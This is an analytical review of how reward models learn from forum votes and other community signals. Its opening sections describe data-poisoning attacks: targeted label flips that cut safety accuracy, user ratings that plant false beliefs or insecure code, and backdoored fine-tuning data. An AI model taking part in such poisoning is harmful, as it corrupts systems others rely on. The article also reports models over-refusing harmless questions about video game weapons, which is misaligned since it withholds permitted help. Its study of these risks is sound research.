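### How much corrupted data changes a model

Changed labels matter only if they change what the model learns. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAFER* with reward models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 102,000 preference pairs from safety datasets, then reversed a small share of the labels and trained new models. They chose which pairs to reverse either at random or by picking those that most strongly favored safe behavior. The table shows the models' accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

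| Labels reversed | 1B model, random | 1B model, targeted | 3B model, random | 3B model, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.3% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 0.5% | 93.2% | 83.1% | 94.7% | 86.9% |
| 1% | 91.9% | 79.7% | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 2.5% | 92.0% | 78.1% | 93.9% | 82.2% |
| 5% | 92.8% | 71.8% | 93.9% | 75.1% |

Randomly reversing labels hardly affected safety, but reversing about 510 well-chosen labels (0.5%) raised the smaller model's error rate from 7.7% to 16.9%. The targeted reversals barely changed accuracy on ordinary chat questions, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed the problem. Randomly reversing 5% of the labels lowered chat accuracy more, by about 5 points.

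Reversed labels do much more damage when they are concentrated on one subject. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, of which 8,000 are similar pairs about drug doses, and someone reverses 5,000 labels. If the reversals are random, about 400 of them affect the drug-dose pairs, and 95% of those pairs keep the right label. If all 5,000 affect drug-dose pairs, 62.5% of the labels on that subject are wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting score difference between the better and the worse response is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, in the random case and ln(0.375/0.625), or about −0.5, in the targeted case. The negative difference means that the model scores the worse response higher, although 95% of all the labels in the dataset are still correct.

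*TLRS-DPO* (2026) found that reversing 20% of the labels at random lowered the result of ordinary DPO by only 8.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an AI model judges the responses.

Brigades tend to concentrate on one subject or person, so their effect should be closer to that of targeted reversals. If 510 pairs all stood at 3 to 2, reversing them would take 1,020 upvotes, a tiny fraction of the 2 million votes that Reddit revokes each day. But a brigade would probably do less harm with the same number of reversals, because Shi and colleagues could search the whole dataset for the most damaging pairs, while a brigade doesn't know which threads a developer will copy.

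### Choosing a bad answer and writing one

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write text, whereas a reward model only has to compare texts. The MIT-led team asked whether one ordinary user could permanently change a chatbot by typing prompts and rating its responses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The user could not edit the responses or access the training data directly. In the main experiments, the user supplied 10% of the 2,000 ratings, and the rest came from an ordinary feedback dataset.

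The ratings changed what the model treated as fact. One false claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. Before training, the model chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterward, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions instead, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the financial news. They got false statements in 16% of answers only after raising the bad ratings to 5,000 out of 10,000. But the original 10% of bad ratings was enough to make the model write code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its solutions. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to replace what it has learned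 with an invented fact.

The number of bad ratings mattered more than their share. A hundred were enough for a statistically significant effect, and the attack using false financial news still succeeded in 73% of multiple-choice questions when honest ratings outnumbered bad ones by 100 to 1. This is partly because, as in the drug dose example, honest ratings on other subjects do little to correct a false claim about the stock market. Developers therefore can't assume that a larger dataset will dilute an attack on a narrow subject.

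Most of these experiments used KTO, a training method that learns from individual ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, the paper reports an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions, and the false claim appeared in 5% of open answers. These numbers are much smaller than those for KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable.

Developers can also train a model on example responses instead of preferences, and corrupted examples seem to carry over into its answers more reliably. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen and Gemma models after corrupting 2% to 10% of the source examples to pair a certain kind of input with a response chosen by an attacker. Across three tasks, one of which consisted of open questions, the models gave the attacker's response to 82% to 100% of new inputs of that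 kind.

Preference training may pass less of the distortion on to a model's output because it changes how probable two responses are relative to each other. A model can learn to give a bad response a higher probability than a good one while both remain so unlikely that it rarely writes either. The type of preference training also matters. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that the further an attacker's goal is from the original model's behavior, the more DPO tends to stay near the original compared with RLHF.

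These differences make it impossible to give one percentage of bad data that a model can tolerate. Half a percent did serious damage when researchers chose the pairs carefully and tested a small reward model on the same subject, while twenty percent did moderate damage when the errors were random and the test covered general ability. Testing a model only on choosing between answers can also make an attack look more successful than it would be in conversation.

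### Attacks on real chatbots

All of these are laboratory results, and the models in the MIT study had only 7 billion parameters. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test. None of these studies documents a real brigade that changed a deployed model.

404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports a related case outside the laboratory. Moderators of r/biohackers, a forum for people who experiment with their own bodies, say that companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy covertly spammed the subreddit so that AI chatbots would pick up their posts. Reddit is an attractive target because chatbots cite it more often than most sources, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026).

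Some of these attempts work. According to TechCentral.ie, Shanzila Ahmed of the marketing agency ReachLLM said that ChatGPT quickly quotes some of the agency's posts, while Reddit immediately removes others. The speed suggests that ChatGPT finds the posts through search, since training and releasing a new model takes much longer. The marketers' success shows that manipulated forum content can reach a chatbot's users. It doesn't show that manipulated votes have changed a model's preferences, because the marketers planted text, not votes.

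An investigator would need the developer's training data and the platform's record of who voted to trace a change in a deployed model to a brigade. Ideally, they would also compare the model with one trained without the suspicious votes. Outsiders normally have none of this, so a successful attack could easily go unnoticed.

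## What does a reward model learn from millions of forum votes?

With enough forum votes, a reward model gets steadily better at recognizing flawed answers, but not at predicting which of two reasonable answers people will prefer. Most of the evidence comes from a 2021 project at Anthropic and a 2025 project by Alibaba's Qwen team.

### Preference-model pre-training

Careful human judgments are expensive, so *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced a training stage called preference-model pre-training. The model learns first from millions of cheap public judgments, then from a few hundred or a few thousand careful ones.

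Most of the public judgments, 5.8 million pairs, came from Stack Exchange. The researchers gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with more downvotes than upvotes scored −1. Two answers to the same question could form a pair if their scores differed. Answers with different vote counts often got the same score. For example, answers with 3 and 4 upvotes both scored 2, and answers with 100 and 150 both scored 7. Acceptance counted for about as much as doubling the votes, so an accepted answer with 3 upvotes scored 3, the same as an unaccepted one with 7.

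Another 1.1 million pairs came from a few dozen subreddits that the researchers thought had the best data. The remaining 1.4 million came from Wikipedia's edit histories. When an editor had undone a change, citing suspected vandalism, the researchers paired the two versions of each affected section and labeled the restored one as better. Vandalism is usually easy to tell from ordinary encyclopedia text, so these pairs probably teach a model little about choosing between two decent answers.

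Before training, the researchers converted every pair into good/bad labels. If answer A beat answer B, the training data contained two copies of A, one marked "good" and one marked "bad", and the model learned to score the "good" copy higher. For B, it learned to score the "bad" copy higher. It never compared A with B directly. The conversion is crude, because an answer with 40 upvotes is marked "bad" if the other has 120. Yet after further training on 500 careful pairs, models first trained on good/bad labels were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than models first trained on the original ranked pairs. With 5,000 careful pairs, the advantage was about 2 points.

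Askell and colleagues had not expected this result. Their explanation is that ranked pairs teach a model how the forum ranks answers, which it then has to partly unlearn if the careful judges rank them differently. To test this, they put 676 meaningless symbols, such as AC and PQ, in a random order. Models first learned a scrambled version of the order and then the true one. The more scrambled the first version was, the less it helped, and beyond a certain point it was worse than no pre-training. Learning only whether a symbol belonged in the top or bottom half helped about as much as learning a moderately scrambled order. Good/bad labels are therefore the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know how closely a forum's preferences match the desired ones. If they match closely, ranked pairs should work better.

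With 500 careful pairs, the forum stage clearly helped only models with more than about a billion parameters. When the researchers trained a model only to tell the better Reddit comment from the worse one, it had an advantage at first but eventually did worse than a model without any forum training. They suspect that it had learned trivial features, such as length or how often certain words occur. Training the model to imitate the better text in each pair at the same time solved the problem.

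Another variant used machine-written text in place of the losing Reddit comment. It did better on two tests that also contain machine-written text, one about common sense and one about summaries. This result is consistent with DialogRPT's difficulty with such text.

### Choosing a forum

In *WorldPM*, short for "world preference modeling", Qwen's researchers investigated what happens as the forum stage grows, which Askell and colleagues had not done. They scored each answer by subtracting downvotes from upvotes, counted acceptance as one more upvote, and paired randomly chosen answers with different scores. Unlike SHP, they had no rule about posting times, so an early answer keeps the benefit of its head start. They describe their approach as consistent with Anthropic's good/bad labels, but their loss compares the two answers directly, the ranked format that had worked less well in 2021.

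To choose a forum, the researchers trained separate versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, and on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone. The table shows how often each version picked the right response in five tests. "Human choices" are preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers, and "checkable answers" are mostly questions about math, science and code. The other three tests each cover several abilities.

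| Test | Stack Exchange | Its mathematics site only | Quora | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices | 62.8% | 62.9% | 60.2% | 55.1% |
| Checkable answers | 62.1% | 62.0% | 57.7% | 59.4% |
| RMB | 76.7% | 75.0% | 66.1% | 59.5% |
| RewardBench | 84.4% | 83.3% | 69.0% | 77.0% |
| RM-Bench | 72.5% | 75.0% | 60.9% | 60.7% |

The researchers credit Stack Exchange's stricter quality control. Another likely reason is that its voters judge self-contained answers to definite questions, which most of these tests also contain. Learning from jokes that Reddit users upvote helps a model little on such tests.

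Quora's disadvantage disappeared when the researchers filtered its pairs. They scored both answers in each pair with an existing reward model and dropped the pair if the scores and the votes favored different answers. Accuracy rose from 66.1% to 76.1% on RMB and from 69.0% to 85.4% on RewardBench. The same filter hardly changed the results for Stack Exchange.

They then trained models on only the discarded pairs. One of these models picked the wrong response in 84% of RewardBench's pairs, so it had learned nearly the opposite preference. The researchers take this as evidence that the discarded votes express human preferences rather than noise, and they argue against filtering.

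That conclusion doesn't follow. Even if the votes were random, the filter would discard the pairs whose votes contradicted the filtering model, and a model trained on those pairs would learn the opposite of the filtering model's preferences. By the same reasoning, a model trained on the remaining pairs learns the filtering model's preferences. Some of Quora's improvement may therefore come from copying another reward model rather than from removing bad votes.

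Other teams have had success selecting their data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after people and AI models had checked or relabeled many of them. One of their models with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3% on seven tests, compared with 73.8% for an earlier open model with 70 billion. Based on their experiments, they attribute the improvement to the curation as well as the amount of data.

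Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, kept all 155,577 Chatbot Arena votes but weighted each one separately, adjusting the weights so that the resulting reward model did well on a small, carefully labeled set. On new science, math and coding questions, the model's loss was 15% lower than with equal weights. Some votes are evidently more useful than others for a given purpose, even if disagreement with another reward model is a poor way to find them.

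### Whether a bigger win teaches more

Developers who drop narrow wins assume that a lead of 20 votes is better evidence than a lead of 1. Qwen's researchers tested this by training separate models on Stack Exchange pairs with different score gaps:

| Test | Gap of 1–2 | Gap of 3–5 | Gap of 6–10 | Gap of 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices | 63.1% | 62.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| Checkable answers | 59.4% | 59.5% | 59.3% | 60.5% |
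| RMB | 73.8% | 76.7% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| RewardBench | 79.9% | 84.2% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| RM-Bench | 75.2% | 73.6% | 73.2% | 71.1% |

They conclude that the gap doesn't affect performance. This is roughly true on average, since the mean score on the five tests stays between 70.3% and 71.3%. But models trained on the smallest gaps score about 5 points lower on RewardBench than those trained on the largest, and 4 points higher on RM-Bench, so the choice may matter for a particular use. Since most Stack Exchange answers get few votes, a developer who kept only pairs with large gaps would lose many pairs for no overall benefit.

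Strength of preference does seem to help when researchers can measure it better. *ResponseRank* (2025) used the paid comparisons in MultiPref and treated agreement among annotators as a sign of a strong preference. Its reward model matched the ordinary method's final RewardBench result with about 30% fewer pairs. (Annotators' response times were not a useful sign.) The two findings are compatible because agreement among people who all judged the same two responses measures how clear the choice was, whereas a vote gap also depends on how many people read the thread.

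### What improves with more votes

For the main experiment, Qwen's researchers made about 15 million pairs from as much of Stack Exchange as they could collect. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, showing each pair only once, and tracked the loss on 12 tests. The results fall into three patterns:

| What the test requires | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
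| Reject an answer with a planted error, or one that is off-topic or incomplete | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Pick the correct answer in math, code, science or instruction following | No improvement | Improves on some tests, gets worse on others | Improves |
| Pick the answer that people or GPT-4 preferred | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The reward model's loss on planted flaws followed a power law, so each doubling of the data lowered it by about the same percentage. This improvement helps developers because a language model trained with reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model that gives high scores to well-written but wrong answers.

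Correctness improved consistently only in the largest model. A plausible reason is that votes teach a model little mathematics, so they can teach it to prefer correct answers only if it can already recognize them. In one example from the paper, a Chatbot Arena visitor preferred a false proof that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The rejected response pointed out that 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The forum-trained model scored the false proof −1.84 and the counterexample 0.76, which under the Bradley–Terry model means a 93% probability that the counterexample is preferred.

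The test counts that judgment as an error because the visitor's choice is the official label. Qwen's researchers suspect that such labels partly explain the lack of progress on preferences. They also point to style, since Chatbot Arena's visitors and GPT-4 tend to favor long, heavily formatted responses, while the forum-trained models gave less weight to style as training continued. When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on most of the preference tests.

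Even with the adjustment, more forum pairs did not help. Style also can't explain the results on HelpSteer2, whose annotators followed detailed guidelines, because adjusting for it hardly changed those results and the models still didn't improve. The researchers leave the question open. The simplest explanation is that Stack Exchange voters and HelpSteer2's annotators want somewhat different things from an answer, so adding more votes from one group won't show what the other wants.

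### Length as a shortcut

Longer answers on Stack Exchange tend to get somewhat more upvotes, perhaps because their writers put in more work. A reward model learns this pattern quickly. Early in training, it picked the higher-voted answer in 82% of pairs where that answer was longer, but only 57% of pairs where it was shorter.

Suppose the longer answer wins 60 of every 100 pairs. With these accuracies, the model picks the longer answer in 49 of those 60 pairs and, wrongly, in 17 of the other 40. It therefore prefers the longer answer 66 times, compared with 60 for the voters. Qwen's researchers measured this kind of exaggeration directly and found that the models' choices were more closely tied to length and formatting than the votes were.

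More training data reduced the model's bias toward longer answers. Its accuracy stayed about the same on pairs where the longer answer won, but kept rising on pairs where the shorter one won. The model seems to learn early that longer answers tend to win, and the rest of training mostly teaches it the exceptions. Larger models also relied less on style. When forum-trained models chose one of 256 chatbot responses to each question, they chose shorter ones as training went on, and the 72B model chose shorter ones than the 7B model.

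A developer without 15 million pairs can remove the shortcut from the data instead. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built *LitBench* from votes on r/WritingPrompts, where users post short stories in response to a prompt. They required at least 10 upvotes per story and a clear difference in votes between the stories in each pair, and used SHP's rule that the winner must be the later post. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so they deleted pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training.

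For comparison, Fein and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on two much larger sets, of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, that skipped some of these steps. Accuracy leveled off at 65% without the timing rule and 70% without the length correction, both below the model trained on the small set. The model trained without the length correction usually preferred the longer story. The test somewhat favors the corrected data because its stories were also balanced by length, so preferring longer stories could not raise a model's score. But this balance also makes the test useful to developers who want to know what a model has learned besides length.

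### How much survives fine-tuning

Developers would normally train a forum-based model further on careful judgments before using it. Qwen's researchers did this with three datasets of different sizes. Each cell in the table gives the 72B model's style-adjusted accuracy, first without the forum stage and then with it.

| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
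|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 60.8% → 69.3% | 67.3% → 70.2% | 72.2% → 73.5% |
| Correct math | 72.8% → 77.7% | 73.7% → 77.8% | 87.8% → 86.2% |
| Planted flaws | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 87.9% → 87.5% |
| Human choices | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
| Harmlessness | 69.4% → 70.3% | 69.6% → 68.4% | 60.5% → 60.0% |

The forum stage helps most when careful data is scarce, as Askell and colleagues also found. With 800,000 careful pairs, the gains are small and some results get slightly worse. Harmlessness benefits little in any column, which is unsurprising because Stack Exchange's voters rarely have to judge whether a question deserves an answer. Predictions of human choices improve a little everywhere. The forum stage apparently teaches the model something useful about such choices that shows up only after fine-tuning.

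The team also used the fine-tuned reward model in reinforcement learning. On the team's five private tests, the resulting chatbot improved by 7.9 points in code, 5.0 in following instructions, 4.6 in creative writing, 2.3 in math and 1.1 in open questions. The gains of 4% to 8% in the paper's summary cover only the three largest.

As the forum stage continued, the larger models stayed good at recognizing harmful requests but became worse at handling harmless ones that sound harmful, such as a question about weapons in a video game. Qwen's researchers suggest that the models are being cautious because information about game weapons might transfer to real ones. They report no test of this explanation, and a refusal would still be useless to the player. Fine-tuning seems to remove most of the problem, since the 72B models then chose correctly at least 97% of the time in a test of questions that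 a model should answer.

An independent comparison suggests that training on a large set of forum votes doesn't guarantee a leading model. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested about 50 reward models on pairs of computer programs. The 72B forum-trained model, fine-tuned on RLHFlow, chose the better program 77.0% of the time, while an 8B model from Liu and colleagues reached 80.0%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forum training, because the two models started from different language models and learned from different carefully prepared data.

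Paul and colleagues nevertheless used preference-model pre-training for their own reward models, with about 110,000 general comparisons instead of forum votes. In an experiment with an 8B model, this stage raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.2%. Their main training data also contains a community signal. When an open-source project had accepted a change to its program and not later undone it, they treated the new version as better than the old one. This is much like using Wikipedia's reverts, except that the edit is preferred to the earlier text.

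### Whether it is a "world preference"

All 15 million preference pairs in the Qwen project come from Stack Exchange. Its researchers used Reddit and Quora only in preliminary comparisons. The project's name, however, implies that its model represents what people in general prefer. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), by other researchers, repeats this idea by describing the pairs as coming from public forums with diverse communities.

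Their best argument for a shared preference is that the subject of the training data hardly matters. The model trained only on mathematics questions did about as well as the one trained on the whole network, even on general conversation. Models trained only on Stack Overflow, or only on the network's 170 or so smaller sites, got similar results.

These sites cover different subjects but have much the same purpose and voting system. On all of them, people ask definite questions, moderators remove chatter, and voters reward complete and correct answers. The similar results are good evidence that this standard transfers between subjects, but weak evidence about people who use other forums or none. The comparison between forums is more relevant to that question. A model trained on the same number of Reddit pairs predicted human choices only 55% of the time. Either Reddit's votes are much noisier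 or its users want something else, and both possibilities are reasons not to assume that one network's votes represent everyone's preferences.

The scaling results also suggest that the model is better described as learning what makes a good answer on a moderated question-and-answer site than what people in general prefer. If it were learning general preferences, it should get better at predicting people's choices as the data grows, and this is where it failed to improve. Qwen's researchers acknowledge that they adjusted only for length and formatting, and that emotional and cultural preferences are hard to capture.

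### Learning one community's taste

Despite the lack of progress on preferences, models can learn taste from votes, at least when they are tested on the same community. In the experiment with r/WritingPrompts, the best reward model picked the higher-voted story 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general chatbot that Fein and colleagues tried, managed 73% without special training. Judging fiction is highly subjective, but the training and test labels came from the same subreddit's readers.

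Researchers have since used this kind of model to measure creativity. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stories by different versions of a language model, using a judge trained to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. A story counts as more creative if the judge predicts it would get more upvotes.

Citations are also a public record of what scientists find valuable. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) treated them as community feedback in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, each matching two papers from the same field and a similar date, with the more cited paper as the winner. Their models read the titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and guessed which paper had more citations. A guess counted as correct only if the model chose the more cited paper in both orders.

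Training raised the accuracy of a 30B model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. Accuracy grew with the amount of data and the size of the model. The improvement also carried over to related judgments by scientists. The same model improved from 76.8% to 88.5% accuracy at predicting which of two conference submissions had the higher review scores.

Citations share some of the weaknesses of upvotes, because a famous author or a fashionable topic attracts readers and therefore citations. Tong and colleagues checked for this by comparing papers linked to the same professor and papers on closely matched topics, and training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points. They acknowledge that some papers become influential only after years of neglect, and a model trained on early citations would learn to rate such papers low.

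A citation-trained judge also served as the reward for a model that proposes research ideas. Three other AI models rated its ideas better than those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when an ordinary language model served as the judge in training, so the citations account for the smaller part of the gain. Nobody has carried out the proposed research to test whether the ideas are good.

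Some newer projects move away from a single community verdict. *WildReward* (2026) builds a reward model from users' replies to a chatbot's answers. An enthusiastic follow-up question counts as approval. If the reply is unclear, the labeling instructions allow the label to be based on a judgment of the answer's quality instead, so some labels don't reflect the user's reaction.

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) separates what a research community values from what one scientist values. Its model starts from a general weighting of six criteria for research proposals. The community's verdict is the majority vote of three AI models that examined the same evidence in hindsight, so the model learns the community's taste from AI judgments rather than scientists' judgments.

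## Is it better to train on one community's signals or on all of them pooled?

Readers of r/AskHistorians and the gaming forum r/2007scape upvote very different comments. A developer can pool votes from both to train one model, which provides more data but averages the two forums' norms. Training a separate model on each forum keeps their norms separate but also preserves the bad ones. A third option is to pool the votes and tell the model which community each vote came from. A model is community-conditioned if the developer either gives it the community's name or trains it only on that community's votes.

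Pooling can make a model much less accurate for a small community with little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose a large forum supplies 9,000 pairs that each match a cautious answer with a blunt one, and a small forum supplies 1,000. The cautious answer wins 80% of the pairs in the large forum and 20% in the small one, or 7,400 of all 10,000. The fitted Bradley–Terry score difference is then ln(0.74/0.26), about 1.05 in favor of caution, so a pooled model picks the cautious answer everywhere and is right 74% of the time. A model that took the forum as an input would pick the blunt answer for the small forum and be right 80% of the time in both. Overall accuracy would rise by only 6 points, but accuracy for the small forum would rise from 20% to 80%.

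### Adding the community's name

Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tested the third option in *COMPO*. They collected 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits, in five groups that each cover one subject but contain communities with different norms. They chose the winner of each pair mostly by Stanford's rules, with a minimum score ratio of 2. For each group, they trained models with and without the subreddit's name in front of the question.

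The first column of the table shows how often reward models picked the winning comment, without the name and then with it. For the other columns, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B with DPO to write replies and asked GPT-4 which of two replies would get more upvotes in the subreddit.

| Group | Reward model accuracy | Wins with the name against without it | Wins with a wrong name against the right one |
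|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% → 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% → 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Politics | 63.4% → 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| History | 64.1% → 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% → 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

The subreddit's name improved the reward models by at most 1.2 points. One reason may be that the question often reveals the subreddit anyway. For the written replies, the name helped less when a separate classifier could guess the subreddit from the question, which fits this explanation.

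The name made a larger difference to the written replies, but GPT-4 may have rewarded a stereotype of each subreddit. So Kumar and colleagues also had people compare replies to about 30 questions for each of eight subreddits, with three judgments per question. These annotators favored the model with the name 46.5% of the time and the one without it 37.1%, and called the rest ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative (50.6% against 27.6%). When a user there asked for trustworthy news sources, the model without the name praised CNN and the New York Times, while the model with it suggested National Review and Fox News, among others. Results were mixed for the history forums, where GPT-4 had found the largest benefit.

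The annotators matched the communities only roughly. Conservatives judged r/Conservative and women judged r/AskWomen, but 42% of the annotators did not use the subreddit they judged even occasionally, and prepared by browsing it for five to ten minutes. They were also predicting other people's votes, not giving their own opinion. The replies evidently sound more like the community to an informed outsider, but nobody posted them to see whether members would upvote them.

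### Fifteen communities, separately and together

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared pooled and separate training more directly. It used 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits about gaming, science, advice, politics and general questions. Half scored above the 95th percentile for their subreddit and half scored below the 70th, and the models had to tell the two groups apart.

The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen popular comment higher than a randomly chosen unpopular one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

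| Model | Trained on all 15 communities | Trained on one community (average of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The last two are encoders, language models that read and classify text but don't write it. For encoders, the advantage of separate training is only 0.01, and the researchers report no test of whether it could be due to chance. Still, each separate model was trained on about 4,000 comments and the pooled ones on about 60,000, so fifteen times as much data did not make up for mixing the communities.

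Logistic regression gained most from separate training, probably because it gives each feature of a comment a single fixed weight, which can't be positive for one forum and negative for another. In another analysis, Goyal and colleagues found that friendly, supportive language was the strongest sign of a popular comment in advice communities but counted slightly against a comment in gaming, science and politics. Talking about oneself also helped in advice communities but hurt in science. An encoder, by contrast, can partly infer the type of forum from the wording.

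Adding the comment being answered improved predictions more than adding information about the community. Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, scored 0.65 when trained on the comments alone, 0.66 with the subreddit's name and description added, and 0.71 with the comment being answered added as well. A developer with a limited budget should probably collect the surrounding thread before building 15 separate models.

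Instructions were a poor substitute for training. The best model that had only been prompted, GPT-4o with the community's description and the preceding comment, scored 0.62. With simple instructions, prompted models rejected more than 80% of the popular comments, often because the comments were short, joking or profane. GPT-5-mini, the newest model tested, did worse than GPT-4o, though current models may do better. DialogRPT, trained on votes from across Reddit, scored 0.59.

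Choosing the less toxic comment in each pair identified the more popular one 45% of the time, which is below chance. The dataset leaves out everything that moderators removed, so this doesn't mean that voters like abuse.

The data also cover only 2016 and 2017 and leave out comments that scored between the 70th and 95th percentiles. (An appendix describes the low-scoring half as the bottom 30%, which would leave out even more.) Leaving out the middle makes the task easier. When the researchers lowered the cutoff for popular comments to the 90th percentile, ModernBERT's score fell from 0.74 to 0.70.

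Separate training can also give worse results. Zhan and colleagues found that some models trained on one subreddit's removals predicted another subreddit's removals better than that subreddit's own model did. They suggest that a new community could start with a model from a similar community. Borrowing a model makes sense for removals because many communities prohibit the same insults. It can also make sense for votes when communities share a purpose, as the WorldPM results for Stack Exchange suggest.

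Small communities stand to lose the most from pooling, but they also have the least data to train a model of their own. Prompting a model with a description of the community doesn't solve this either. *CommunityBench* gave 17 models a community's profile and asked which of about four comments its members preferred. The best model was right 40% of the time, and accuracy was lower for communities with few subscribers. A compromise is to train a shared model and then adapt it. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) proposes giving each participant a jointly trained reward model to fine-tune on its own preferences.

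### Learning from what is typical

Some communities have no votes to train on. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* tries to infer their preferences from the replies they accept, as follows:

1. An existing model converts every post and reply in the community into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like coordinates. Texts with similar meanings get nearby coordinates.
2. For a new post, the method finds the 150 most similar earlier posts and collects the replies to them.
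3. It measures how densely those replies surround each candidate reply to the new post.
4. It labels the candidate in the denser region "preferred" and the other "rejected", and DPO trains on the resulting pairs.

The density around a candidate is an average over the k collected replies:

density = (1/k) × [exp(−d₁²/2σ²) + … + exp(−dₖ²/2σ²)]

Each d is the distance from the candidate to one earlier reply, and σ controls how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. With σ = 1 and three earlier replies, a candidate at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 has a density of 0.54. One at distances of 1.5, 2 and 3 has a density of 0.16, so the first candidate ranks higher.

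The researchers checked the method on pairs from the Stanford dataset, where the votes are known. They compared it with a density based on 1,000 random replies and with Stanford's own reward model, which was trained on the votes.

| Subreddit | Random replies | Replies to similar posts | Trained on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/askbaking | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 51% | 57% | 72% |
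| r/askhistorians | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| r/changemyview | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/asksocialscience | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 49% | 65% | 72% |

Density around similar posts averages 64%, compared with 57% for random replies and 72% for the model trained on votes. So norms seem to vary within a community depending on what someone asked, as well as between communities.

However, the method measures how typical a reply is, not whether readers approved of it. The earlier replies in this test include both the winners and the losers of the Stanford pairs, so the density calculation doesn't separate replies readers liked from those they liked less. In the table, typical replies tend to win, but the reason could be something simple such as length, and the researchers did not compare their method with choosing the longer reply. They point out that accuracy rises as the gap in votes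 grows, which they consider inconsistent with a fixed bias. But a bias toward thorough replies could produce the same pattern if thorough replies win by larger margins.

*Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception* (2016) supports part of the idea. It found that communities respond better to contributions written in their usual style, but not to contributions on their usual topics. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humor, so a method that favors typical replies would work poorly there.

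The researchers then trained models for communities without preference labels: eating disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and separate forums, and Russian-language VK groups that document a conflict. Three AI models judged which replies were more relevant and more authentic. The table shows how often they preferred the density-trained model's replies to those of three alternatives: an unadapted model, the same kind of model with community examples in its prompt, and one trained to imitate the community's text.

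| Community | Against the unadapted model | Against examples in the prompt | Against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict groups, VK | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The last column matters most, because imitation uses the same text without preference pairs. Density's win rate against imitation was between 4 and 8 points above the 50% expected from equal models. On 200 examples, the AI judges agreed with the majority of three human experts 78% of the time, which is reasonable for a subjective task but low enough to make a win rate of 53.8% uncertain. The judges also defined authenticity as matching the community's tone and style, so the test partly measures the same typicality that the method selects for.

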